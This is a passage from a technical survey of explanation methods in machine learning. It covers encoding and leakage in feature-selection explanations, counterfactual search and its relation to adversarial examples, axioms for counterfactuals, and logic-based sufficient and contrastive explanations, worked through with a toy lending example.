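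Such a network can serve as an evaluator, called EVAL-X, which scores the features selected by any method. In REAL-x, it replaces the jointly trained predictor, and the selector learns to choose features that it scores highly. The table shows results on all ten MNIST digits, including those for a version of REAL-x with joint training, which Jethani and colleagues added as a control.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
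|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-x with joint training | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-x | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the value of that pixel gives almost no information about the digit. The control shows that REAL-x's advantage comes from the random subsets, not from its optimizer.

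The L2X result is close to a worst case, because for each method Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of that of a model using all the pixels. On artificial data, where L2X selected four or five of eleven features, its accuracy under EVAL-X differed by little more than one percentage point. However, L2X selected the control-flow feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-x always selected it.

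EVAL-X is itself a trained network and can be wrong. To check it, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the eleven features. EVAL-X scored the selections slightly lower than these models did but ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X had an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-x had an average rank of 1.08, its jointly trained version 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings show that the areas made medical sense, but they don't establish that the network relied on them.

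### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical definition. A selector $\mathcal{E}$ encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

$$P\big(Y \mid X_S=x_S,\; \mathcal{E}(X)=S\big) \neq P\big(Y \mid X_S=x_S\big)$$

The left side is what a reader can infer from the explanation, and the right side is what the reader can infer from the selected values alone. The definition applies to a model's prediction as well as to a label in the data.

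They prove that encoding requires two conditions. The selected values must not determine whether the selector would choose that subset, and the choice must add information about the label. The toy selector meets both. It shows collateral for three of the four inputs with $x_3=0$, so that value does not determine the choice. Those three inputs are refusals and the fourth is an approval, so the choice determines the class among these four.

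A selector that always shows collateral does not encode the decision, because its choice is constant. A selector can also vary its choice without encoding the decision, for example by flipping a coin to choose between the job and the guarantor, because the coin flip is unrelated to the decision.

The definition covers several patterns that earlier researchers had described informally. In *position-based* encoding, the selected features are irrelevant and only their position matters. A selector might show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when a cold is likely. In *marginal* encoding, the selector leaves out a control-flow feature such as troponin. In *prediction-based* encoding, the selector works out the label from the whole input and then shows whichever feature best supports it. If a review says the day was terrible and the movie was not great, the selector may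 show "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review, even though it describes the day.

The toy selector uses prediction-based encoding without needing a jointly trained predictor. It minimizes the code length under the true probabilities, which is the criterion EVAL-X uses to score selectors. Training on random subsets therefore prevents arbitrary codes but not prediction-based encoding.

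### Scores that detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score that ranks explanations. A *weak* detector gives its best possible score only to non-encoding explanations. A *strong* detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

Two earlier scores, ROAR and FRESH, meet neither standard. As Puli and colleagues formalize them, both test the features that the selector left out, ROAR by masking the selected ones and FRESH by removing them. An explanation gets the best score if the remaining features cannot predict the label. In the chest pain example, suppose the selector shows the informative image and leaves out troponin. If troponin and the other image cannot predict the patient's risk by themselves, the explanation gets a perfect score despite the omission.

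EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its best score requires the selected values to predict the label as well as the whole input does, in which case knowing which features were selected adds no information about the label. But a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable. In the toy lender example with one feature allowed, a selector that always shows collateral gets −0.406 bits and the encoding selector gets −0.208, so EVAL-X ranks the encoding selector higher.

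STRIPE-X adds a penalty for the information that the choice gives away:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_S;Y \mid X_S=x_S)\right]$$

Here $E_S$ is 1 if the selector chooses the subset $S$ and 0 otherwise. The expected information is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. For the toy selector it is 0.320 bits, so the toy selector scores below the one that always shows collateral for any $\alpha$ above 0.62. At $\alpha=20$, the value that Puli and colleagues used throughout, the toy selector scores −6.6 bits. An explanation that does not encode cannot score below $-H(Y)$, which is −0.954 bits for the lender, so any explanation that scores lower must encode.

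They tested the scores on images with four patches. A color patch determined whether the label came from the animal in the top picture or the bottom one, each a cat or a dog. The scores in the table use natural logarithms, which puts the line at −0.69. Higher is better in every column.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the color and the animal that sets the label | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
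| always the bottom animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| a patch whose position stands for the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch that best supports the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| the animal that sets the label, without the color | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

When Puli and colleagues then limited REAL-x to one patch, it chose the animal that determined the label and left out the color on every image. In a simulation that allowed one feature, it made the same kind of choice on at least 80% of inputs. This is consistent with its perfect record on control-flow features in the earlier tests, because there it could select as many features as it needed.

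The guarantee behind STRIPE-X is weaker than the term "strong detector" suggests. For a given pair of explanations, one that encodes and one that does not, the theorem guarantees that some large enough $\alpha$ ranks the pair correctly. The less an explanation encodes, the larger $\alpha$ may have to be, so no single value is certain to work for all explanations. A large $\alpha$ also magnifies estimation errors. In the image test, the best explanation lost 0.04 points for encoding, although it did not encode.

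The strong-detector standard is also debatable. An explanation that always shows the same irrelevant feature does not encode, so a strong detector must rank it above an informative explanation whose choice of features gives away a little about the prediction.

### Encoding without a trained selector

A language model can produce the same kind of explanation when asked for one. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the movie. A second sentence either confirmed which adjective described which or told the reader to swap them. They asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and select all the words it had based its answer on.

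For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", the language model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In over 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that described the movie but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective did so. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the line at −0.69. The reviews followed a fixed template, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary text. But the result shows that explicitly instructing the model to include every relevant word was not enough to prevent these omissions.

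Heatmap methods have a related problem. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024, *Saliency Methods are Encoders*) tested twelve of them on small logic puzzles built from AND, OR and XOR. Some inputs had no effect on the answer, and the researchers knew in every case which ones mattered. They masked the low-scoring inputs and trained a new network on the rest.

The new networks were often more accurate than logical deduction from the remaining relevant inputs would allow. Statistical guessing could explain much of the excess accuracy on AND and OR puzzles, but not on XOR puzzles. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found cases where the new network gave different answers even though the same relevant inputs remained, so it must have used the pattern of masked and irrelevant inputs. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and KernelSHAP rarely showed this effect on the simpler puzzles, but all the methods showed it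 on the hardest XOR puzzle. The cause is still unclear.

### Selecting without looking ahead

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, set a stricter standard, which requires that the choice of features reveal nothing extra about the label or the values of the hidden features. They prove that a selector meets this standard if and only if the probability of choosing a subset depends only on the values in that subset.

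The toy lender shows how this definition differs from the earlier one. Suppose the selector shows collateral whenever there is any, and otherwise shows two features that determine the decision. For (1,1,0), it shows the job and the guarantor. These two values ensure approval, so the choice of features adds no information about the class, and the selector does not encode in the sense of Puli and colleagues. But because the explanation leaves out collateral, it also reveals that the applicant has none, which Oosterhuis and colleagues count as leakage.

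*Sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR) reveals features in steps. At each step it either stops or selects another feature to reveal, using only the values it has already revealed, and it never removes a feature from the explanation. A hidden value therefore cannot influence the choice.

For the toy lender, SUWR could reveal collateral first and stop if there is any. If not, it would reveal the guarantor, stop if there is none, and otherwise reveal the job. The refused applicant would see that she has neither collateral nor a guarantor, the same two features that the information objective selected earlier.

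SUWR has to choose the first feature before seeing any feature values, so it can show more features than necessary. Someone with a guarantor but no job or collateral would see all three features, although the lack of a job and collateral already settles the refusal. On average, this procedure shows 1.75 features, while the smallest subsets that settle the decision average 1.5.

Ruling out encoding loses more information when the explanation must have exactly one feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that, if every combination of feature values can occur, a one-feature explanation without encoding must show the same feature for every input. The lender's best option is then to show collateral for every applicant, which gives 0.549 bits instead of 0.747. Much of the advantage of choosing the feature separately for each applicant came from encoding.

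Oosterhuis and colleagues also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every selector without leakage when all combinations of values can occur. A selector for three binary features is a counterexample. It shows the first two features if they are 0 and 1, the last two if they are 0 and 1, the first and third if they are 1 and 0, and all three for (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). Each choice depends only on the values shown. But every feature is missing from some explanation, so no blind first step could lead to all of them. Some selectors without leakage therefore do not need the blind step, although no one has a practical way to train them.

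To test other methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible without it on a problem with ten binary features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-x and TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, which is impossible without leakage given the formula for the label. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

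Avoiding leakage did not reduce SUWR's accuracy on six artificial datasets. It predicted the held-out labels at least as well as the four other methods, possibly because a code learned from the training data does not work on new data. SUWR has to call the selector at every step, which is slow for large inputs, so for images of clothing it revealed patches of nine pixels at a time to take fewer steps.

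### Filling the gaps with plausible values

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces hidden features with random values instead of zeros, to prevent the predictor from inferring which ones are hidden.

Ellinson and colleagues claim a guarantee for an ideal version, in which each feature is either fully shown or fully replaced and the replacements fit the values that remain. The working version replaces features only partly and draws each replacement independently of the other features, which can reveal what was replaced. In the toy lender example where $x_4$ is an exact copy of collateral, a random replacement for $x_3$ would disagree with $x_4$ half the time, and the predictor could learn to detect that mismatch.

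In practice the traces seem to matter little. Ellinson and colleagues tested how often each method selected a *switch feature*, whose range determines which formula sets the label. They prove that a jointly trained method that replaces hidden features with a fixed value can, without losing accuracy, omit the switch at least as often as the switch's more common setting occurs. In their data each setting occurs half the time. INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while the median for Hide&Seek was 100%. Adding the missing switch to INVASE's selections would have raised the share of relevant features it found to at least 99.8%, so it missed almost no other relevant features. Hide&Seek still selected the switch more than 99.4% of the time when the features were strongly correlated.

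Random replacements limit what the predictor can learn from the gaps, but a person who reads the explanation still sees which features the selector chose. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-x as free of leakage because its predictor cannot learn a code, yet REAL-x encoded the prediction in its choice of feature when it could show only one. A penalty high enough to limit Hide&Seek to one feature could cause the same problem. Karner found a similar limit when adapting L2X to what each user already knows, and concluded that no computationally practical version of that method could avoid encoding altogether.

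### Encoding image regions in isolation

In image models, information can also leak through the features themselves. Some classifiers explain a decision by crediting evidence to parts of the image, such as a bird's wing. If they use a vision transformer, each layer combines information from patches across the whole image, so the features at the wing may describe the rest of the bird. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested for this by processing each region with all the other patches removed.

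On photographs of 200 bird species, the accuracy of one such classifier, ProtoViT, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to random guessing. Four other part-based classifiers lost between 33 and 48 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred because these networks had never processed a region by itself, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the final layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%, but ProtoViT reached only 15.4%. ProtoViT reached 44.8% when the researchers used their own image parts as regions, so its choice of regions explains only part of the drop.

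A second test measured how much of the evidence attributed to a part remained after that part's pixels were removed from the image. At least 62% remained for each of the five part-based classifiers.

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that processes every part separately and adds up the evidence from single parts and from pairs. On three datasets, its accuracy was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points lower than that of the same model without isolation. The contribution it assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, while no competing method exceeded 0.34. As with rationales, this method requires a new classifier and cannot explain an existing one.

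### What a counterfactual can hide

A counterfactual point is a complete input, so anyone with access to the model can check it with one run. If the lender approves (1,1,0), then a guarantor would have reversed the refusal of (1,0,0), regardless of how the search found that point. The check uses the original model rather than a second network trained alongside the search, which could have learned to decode the prediction from the choice of features.

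The choice of counterfactual can still reveal facts that the explanation does not mention. A guarantor helps a refused applicant only if the applicant has a job. The complete point (1,1,0) includes the job, but a letter that states only the change would leave it out. The job then plays the same role as troponin in the chest pain example, because it determines whether the guarantor matters.

Puli and colleagues point out that encoding explanations can change for reasons a reader cannot see, and so can shortened counterfactuals. Take two refused applicants, (1,0,0) and (0,0,0), neither of whom has a guarantor or collateral. The lender may tell the first that a guarantor would have been enough, but can only tell the second about collateral. If they compare letters, they will find nothing that explains the difference. The first applicant might also give up her job before finding a guarantor,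 and the lender would refuse her again.

A single counterfactual can also hide the alternatives. A lender may truthfully tell a refused applicant that collateral would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a guarantor would have worked too. One run of the model can confirm that adding collateral flips the decision, but finding out whether it is the smallest or the only such change requires a search.

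## Searching for a change that flips the prediction

When a model has numerical features, there are infinitely many altered inputs to consider, so Wachter and colleagues treat finding the smallest change that flips the prediction as an optimization problem. They adjust the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights on fixed data.

### Balancing the target against the distance

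The counterfactual point is the $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is a numerical output, such as a credit score, and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The first term penalizes missing that output, and the second penalizes distance from the original input $x$. The weight $\lambda$ controls how heavily a miss is penalized. Maximizing over $\lambda$ makes the penalty for any miss infinite, so the ideal solution is the nearest point that gives exactly $y'$. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

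Suppose a second lender computes the score $s(x)=3x_1+x_2-5$ and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant at (1,1) scores −1. With a target of 0 and squared Euclidean distance, the solution for a fixed $\lambda$ is

$$x'=(1,1)+\frac{\lambda}{1+10\lambda}\,(3,1),\qquad s(x')=-\frac{1}{1+10\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$ this gives (1.27, 1.09) and a score of −0.09, and at $\lambda=10$, (1.297, 1.099) and a score of −0.01. As $\lambda$ grows, the points approach (1.3, 1.1), which lies on the boundary, but the lender still refuses the applicant at every finite $\lambda$. A search that must produce an approval therefore needs a target score slightly above 0.

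A neural network has no such formula. Wachter and colleagues use a standard gradient-based optimizer, which can get stuck at a local optimum, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

### The distance decides which features the explanation names

Minimizing Euclidean distance spreads the change over both features. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so minimizing it favors changing $x_1$, the feature that raises the score most per unit. The nearest boundary point then becomes (4/3, 1).

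Features with different units need rescaling first. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median. A change of a given size then counts as smaller in a feature that varies widely across the population. If $x_2$ has four times the MAD of $x_1$, the smallest rescaled change that flips the prediction is to $x_2$ alone.

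| Distance | Nearest boundary point | Features named |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1.3, 1.1) | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| L1 | (4/3, 1) | $x_1$ |
| L1 divided by MAD, with $x_2$ varying four times as much | (1, 2) | $x_2$ |

All three explanations are true of the same model and the same applicant. Which features they name depends on the distance.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, unscaled Euclidean distance produced a grade average of 8.4, impossible on the usual four-point scale. The exam score barely changed, because changes on its larger numerical scale added more to the distance. With L1 distance scaled by MAD,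 the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

### Several counterfactuals at once

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, searches for $k$ counterfactual points together:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \ell\big(f(c_i),y'\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

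The determinant is larger when the points are more diverse. For two points a distance $D$ apart, it equals $1-1/(1+D)^2$, which is 0 when the points are identical and approaches 1 as $D$ grows.

The loss $\ell$ also differs from Wachter's. For a desired approval it is $\max(0,\,1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's raw score, so it is zero once the score reaches 1. A squared loss with a target probability of 1 would keep favoring higher scores long after the decision had flipped. But the margin in DiCE's loss can still move the counterfactual further past the decision boundary than it needs to go. For the linear lender, with L1 distance, equal scales and DiCE's default weights, a single counterfactual would be (5/3, 1), twice as far away as necessary.

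Rewarding diversity can also add pointless changes. The toy lender's refused applicant is (1,0,0), and we measure distance as the share of features that differ. The natural pair of counterfactuals is (1,1,0), which adds a guarantor, and (1,0,1), which adds collateral. But at the default weights, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$, the pair (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) scores better. Its second point adds collateral and also takes away the job, only because this makes the two points more different. The natural pair scores better if $\lambda_1$ is above 0.66.

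After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the prediction stays flipped. Users can also hold features constant or limit their range. Without such limits, the results can be useless as advice. For a 22-year-old single woman whom a model predicted to earn at most $50,000, one counterfactual was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets. Nearly all its points flipped the prediction, even when they requested ten per input. The sets were usually more diverse than those of other methods but, as expected, farther from the original inputs. Mothilal and Tan later found that between 68% and 99% of DiCE's points were valid on the hospital admission model, depending on the setting. On three smaller datasets, at least 96% were valid. DiCE remains a standard baseline, for example in *Algorithmic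 Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

### Searching without gradients

Some models, such as random forests, have no useful gradients, and outsiders can often only submit inputs and observe predictions. For these cases, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, developed Growing Spheres. It needs neither training data nor access to the model's internals. The aim is to minimize

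$$\lVert x-e\rVert_2+\gamma\,\lVert x-e\rVert_0$$

where $e$ is the altered input and the second norm counts the changed features. The algorithm handles the two terms in turn. It first samples points in a small ball around the input and halves the radius until none of them flips the prediction. It then samples in successive layers outward and takes the closest point that flips. Finally, it resets the smallest remaining change to zero, one feature at a time, until another reset would undo the flip.

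Laugel and colleagues applied it to a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be unpopular, the explanation changed just two features, both measures of how widely related content had been shared.

The two-step search can miss the point that minimizes its own objective. In the linear example, a search with thin layers and dense sampling finds a point near (1.3, 1.1). Resetting $x_2$ to 1 would lower the score to −0.1, so the algorithm keeps both changes. With $\gamma=1$, the objective is 2.32 at (1.3, 1.1) but only 1.33 at (4/3, 1).

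### Closest possible worlds

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the idea of a nearest alternative to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In their analysis, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. In the closest world where the refused applicant has a guarantor, she still has her job and still lacks collateral. The lender approves (1,1,0), so it is true that she would have received the loan if she had had a guarantor.

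A counterfactual search works in the opposite direction, starting from the approval and looking for the closest input that produces it. Here (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) tie for closest. Lewis allowed for ties and required a claim about what *would* be the case to hold in all the closest worlds. By that rule, if the lender had approved her, she would still have had her job, and she would have had a guarantor or collateral. It is false that she would have had a guarantor, because in one of the two closest worlds she has collateral but no guarantor. A search that returns only (1,1,0) therefore shows only that she *might* have had a guarantor.

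A single counterfactual also cannot show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, so their predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions.

Returning a point that is merely close creates the opposite problem, because the explanation may include a change that has no effect on the prediction. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan counterfactual that also changes the applicant's gender, which would make gender look like a cause of the refusal. The lost job in the DiCE example is another such change. Lewis himself regarded the vague notion of similarity between worlds as the weak point of his theory, and the search has the same weakness because it depends on the choice of distance.

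### Deleting, flipping and flipping to a named class

People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology, cited in *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020), concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive in this way. The answer to "why P rather than Q?" depends on Q. Loan examples don't show this dependence because they have only two classes, which leaves only one possible Q.

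*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses the example of a three-class classifier that selects where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favorite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

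On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the prediction is the mountain. Three different operations on this input are easy to confuse:

- *Deleting* the temperature leaves an observer who knows only that the friend likes climbing. If all temperatures are equally likely, so are all three destinations. The output has become uninformative, but no other destination has replaced the mountain.
- *Flipping* the prediction means changing a value so that any other destination results. A hot or freezing day would do this, and so would a friend who prefers reading or skiing.
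- *Flipping to a named class* is more specific. Only a hot day leads to the beach. A freezing day leads to the cinema, as does a change of activity.

Wachter's objective performs the third operation, since $y'$ is the desired output. Replacing a feature with zero can make the first two operations hard to distinguish, because zero may be a real value, as it is in the toy lender.

A further variant searches for a *pertinent positive*, the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction when all others take a default value such as zero (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021, *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*). This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency, which requires the prediction to stay the same for every value of the other features.

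### The dispute over adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, often with changes to an image that are too small for people to see. The usual search for one also minimizes the distance to the original while changing the output. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that for linear scores, Wachter's method and two well-known attacks can reach the same point under suitable settings. One of these attacks, DeepFool, takes the step

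$$-\frac{s(x)}{\lVert\nabla s(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla s(x)$$

For the linear lender this is (0.3, 0.1), which leads to (1.3, 1.1) again.

Wachter and colleagues call such an attack "a counterfactual by a different name" but see two differences. Attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many variables, and the resulting images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they do not represent possible worlds.

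Browne and Swift reject both grounds. Changing a single pixel has fooled image classifiers, so an attack can be as sparse as any explanation. Adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift think an explanation differs from an attack because it changes features that people can understand as reasons, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than features like the brightness of a pixel.

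Freiesleben replies that adversarial examples and counterfactuals cannot be distinguished by whether the changed features are meaningful, because researchers have developed attacks on tabular data as well as informative counterfactuals for images. For example, an applicant might trick a bank by claiming to have two more pets than she does, and the number of pets is a meaningful feature. Freiesleben proposes two criteria instead. First, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Second, a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Freiesleben (2022) says more simply in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* that adversarial examples change the prediction without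 changing what the model is meant to predict.

Misclassification is the more convincing criterion, and it explains why one equation can produce both kinds of point. The true label does not appear in the equation, so the search can return a point whether or not the new prediction is correct. But the criterion requires a true label. If the lender's model predicts repayment, adding pets, which have no effect on repayment, can make the prediction wrong. Browne and Swift point out that if the model's output is the lending decision itself, there may be no independent fact to compare it with. A misclassified counterfactual also still describes the model accurately, because if two more pets flip the decision, the model does respond to pets.

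### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

In February 2026, Amgoud and Cooper examined which properties a method for producing counterfactual explanations can have at the same time. They treated an explanation as a set of feature values and defined nine axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
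| Equivalence | Inputs with the same prediction get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the input has. |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only values that all inputs with this prediction share. |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the values in the explanation flips the prediction, whatever the new values are. |
| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the input does not have. |
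| Strong Validity | No input with the values in the explanation gets the original prediction. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the values in the explanation into the input flips its prediction. |

They prove that certain combinations of these axioms define five types of counterfactual. The toy lender's refusal of (1,0,0) has an explanation of each type, and the table lists the smallest ones.

| Type | Defining axioms | Explanations of the refusal | Always exists |
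|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no collateral | no |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no guarantor; no collateral | no |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | collateral; a job with a guarantor | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | collateral | no |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | a guarantor; collateral | yes |

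"Sufficient" here means enough to change the decision, whereas a sufficient subset is enough to keep it the same. The necessary types list current values that would have to change, so they resemble contrastive subsets. The sceptical sufficient row doesn't include a guarantor because having one helps only applicants with a job.

Amgoud and Cooper found seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy together, and Success belongs to all of them. It conflicts with each of these pairs:

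- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Coreness and Non-Triviality

Each of the other three sets combines Success and Non-Triviality with two of Equivalence, Feasibility and Novelty. Without Success, the axioms do not conflict, because a method that never returns an explanation trivially satisfies the other eight.

Some conflicts follow from the definitions. Feasibility and Weak Validity conflict because putting an input's own values back into it changes nothing. Other conflicts depend on the classifier. The toy lender's approved applicants have no value in common, so an approval has no global necessary reason. The approval of (1,1,0) has no sceptical sufficient reason either. The only values that differ from this applicant's are no job, no guarantor and collateral, and the lender approves an applicant with all three, so no combination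 of them can guarantee a refusal.

Sceptical necessary reasons always exist when every feature has two possible values, but they may not exist when features have more. For example, on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the prediction is the cinema. A hot day would change it to the beach, but a mild day would not. No value or pair of values in this input flips the prediction under every possible replacement.

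Nearly all existing counterfactual methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, produce credulous sufficient reasons, which guarantee a flip for the input being explained but not for any other. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because one short statement covers every possible replacement value. They base this on earlier psychological research and did not test it with users.

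They also compared how hard it is to check an explanation with how hard it is to find one. For a classifier written as a logical formula over binary features, checking that a change flips the prediction takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking that no closer change exists is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding even one input with a different prediction is NP-hard.

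## Exact relations between sufficient subsets and flipping subsets

A search like DiCE's can show that a change flips the prediction, but not that every change to fewer features would fail. Logic-based methods can show both. They encode the model as a set of constraints and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying the constraints or proves that none exists. Researchers in this field define sufficient and contrastive subsets exactly and have proved that the full list of either kind determines the other.

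### Explanations with no feature to spare

Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. A subset $S$ is sufficient for the prediction $f(x)$ if

$$\text{for all } z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

and a subset $C$ is contrastive if

$$\text{for some } z:\quad f(z_C; x_{\bar C}) \neq f(x)$$

The set of all features is always sufficient, so a useful explanation has to leave some out. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines an *abductive explanation* (AXp) as a minimal sufficient subset, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It defines a *contrastive explanation* (CXp) as a minimal contrastive subset.

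Adding features to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient because more of the input is fixed, and adding features to a contrastive subset keeps it contrastive because more of the input is free to change. We can therefore test whether a subset is minimal by trying to remove each feature once. A simple algorithm finds an AXp by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the solver proves that the rest are still sufficient. For the refused applicant, it drops the job but keeps the lack of a guarantor and the lack of collateral, giving {2,3}.

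A sufficient subset can be minimal without being the smallest. For an applicant with a job (feature 1), a guarantor (feature 2) and collateral (feature 3), the collateral alone ensures approval, and so do the job and the guarantor together. Both {3} and {1,2} are minimal, although {1,2} has twice as many features.

### Sufficiency as zero entropy

These definitions contain no probabilities, yet they match a special case of the information objective. If the features are discrete and every combination of values has a positive probability, then

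$$S \text{ is sufficient for } f(x) \iff H\big(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big) = 0$$

If $S$ is sufficient, every input with the values $x_S$ gets the same prediction, so the entropy of the prediction given these values is zero. Conversely, if this entropy is zero, one class has probability 1 among the inputs with these values. Each of these inputs has positive probability, so they must all get that class. Since $x$ is one of them, the class is $f(x)$, and $S$ is sufficient.

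In the toy lender, the entropy is 0 bits given that the applicant lacks both collateral and a guarantor, 1 bit given only that they lack a guarantor, and 0.811 bits given only that they lack collateral. It is also 0.811 bits given only that they have a job, even though having a job makes approval likely and lacking collateral makes refusal likely. So when the entropy is above zero, it does not show whether the selected values support the actual prediction. The code length from the information objective does show this, and it is zero for exactly the same subsets as the entropy.

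A subset of features is contrastive exactly when the prediction is still uncertain once all the other features are known. Tan's 2025 objective averages this uncertainty over all inputs.

The equivalence fails if some combinations never occur. With the unused copy of collateral, $x_4$, in the data, the values $x_2=0$ and $x_4=0$ leave no uncertainty about the refusal. But {2,4} is not sufficient, because the lender's rule would approve an input with $x_3=1$ and $x_4=0$. (How to treat such inputs is the subject of the next section but one.)

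### Why each list determines the other

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. This follows because a subset is sufficient if and only if the features outside it do not form a contrastive subset. Both conditions mean that no change to the features outside the subset can flip the prediction.

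1. Every sufficient subset meets every contrastive subset. If they had no feature in common, someone could flip the prediction by changing the contrastive subset while the sufficient subset kept its values, which contradicts sufficiency.
2. Every set that meets all the CXps is sufficient. If it were not, the features outside it would form a contrastive subset. That subset would contain a CXp, and the set would miss it.
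3. The sufficient subsets are therefore the sets that meet all the CXps, and the minimal ones among them are the AXps. The same argument works with the two kinds exchanged.

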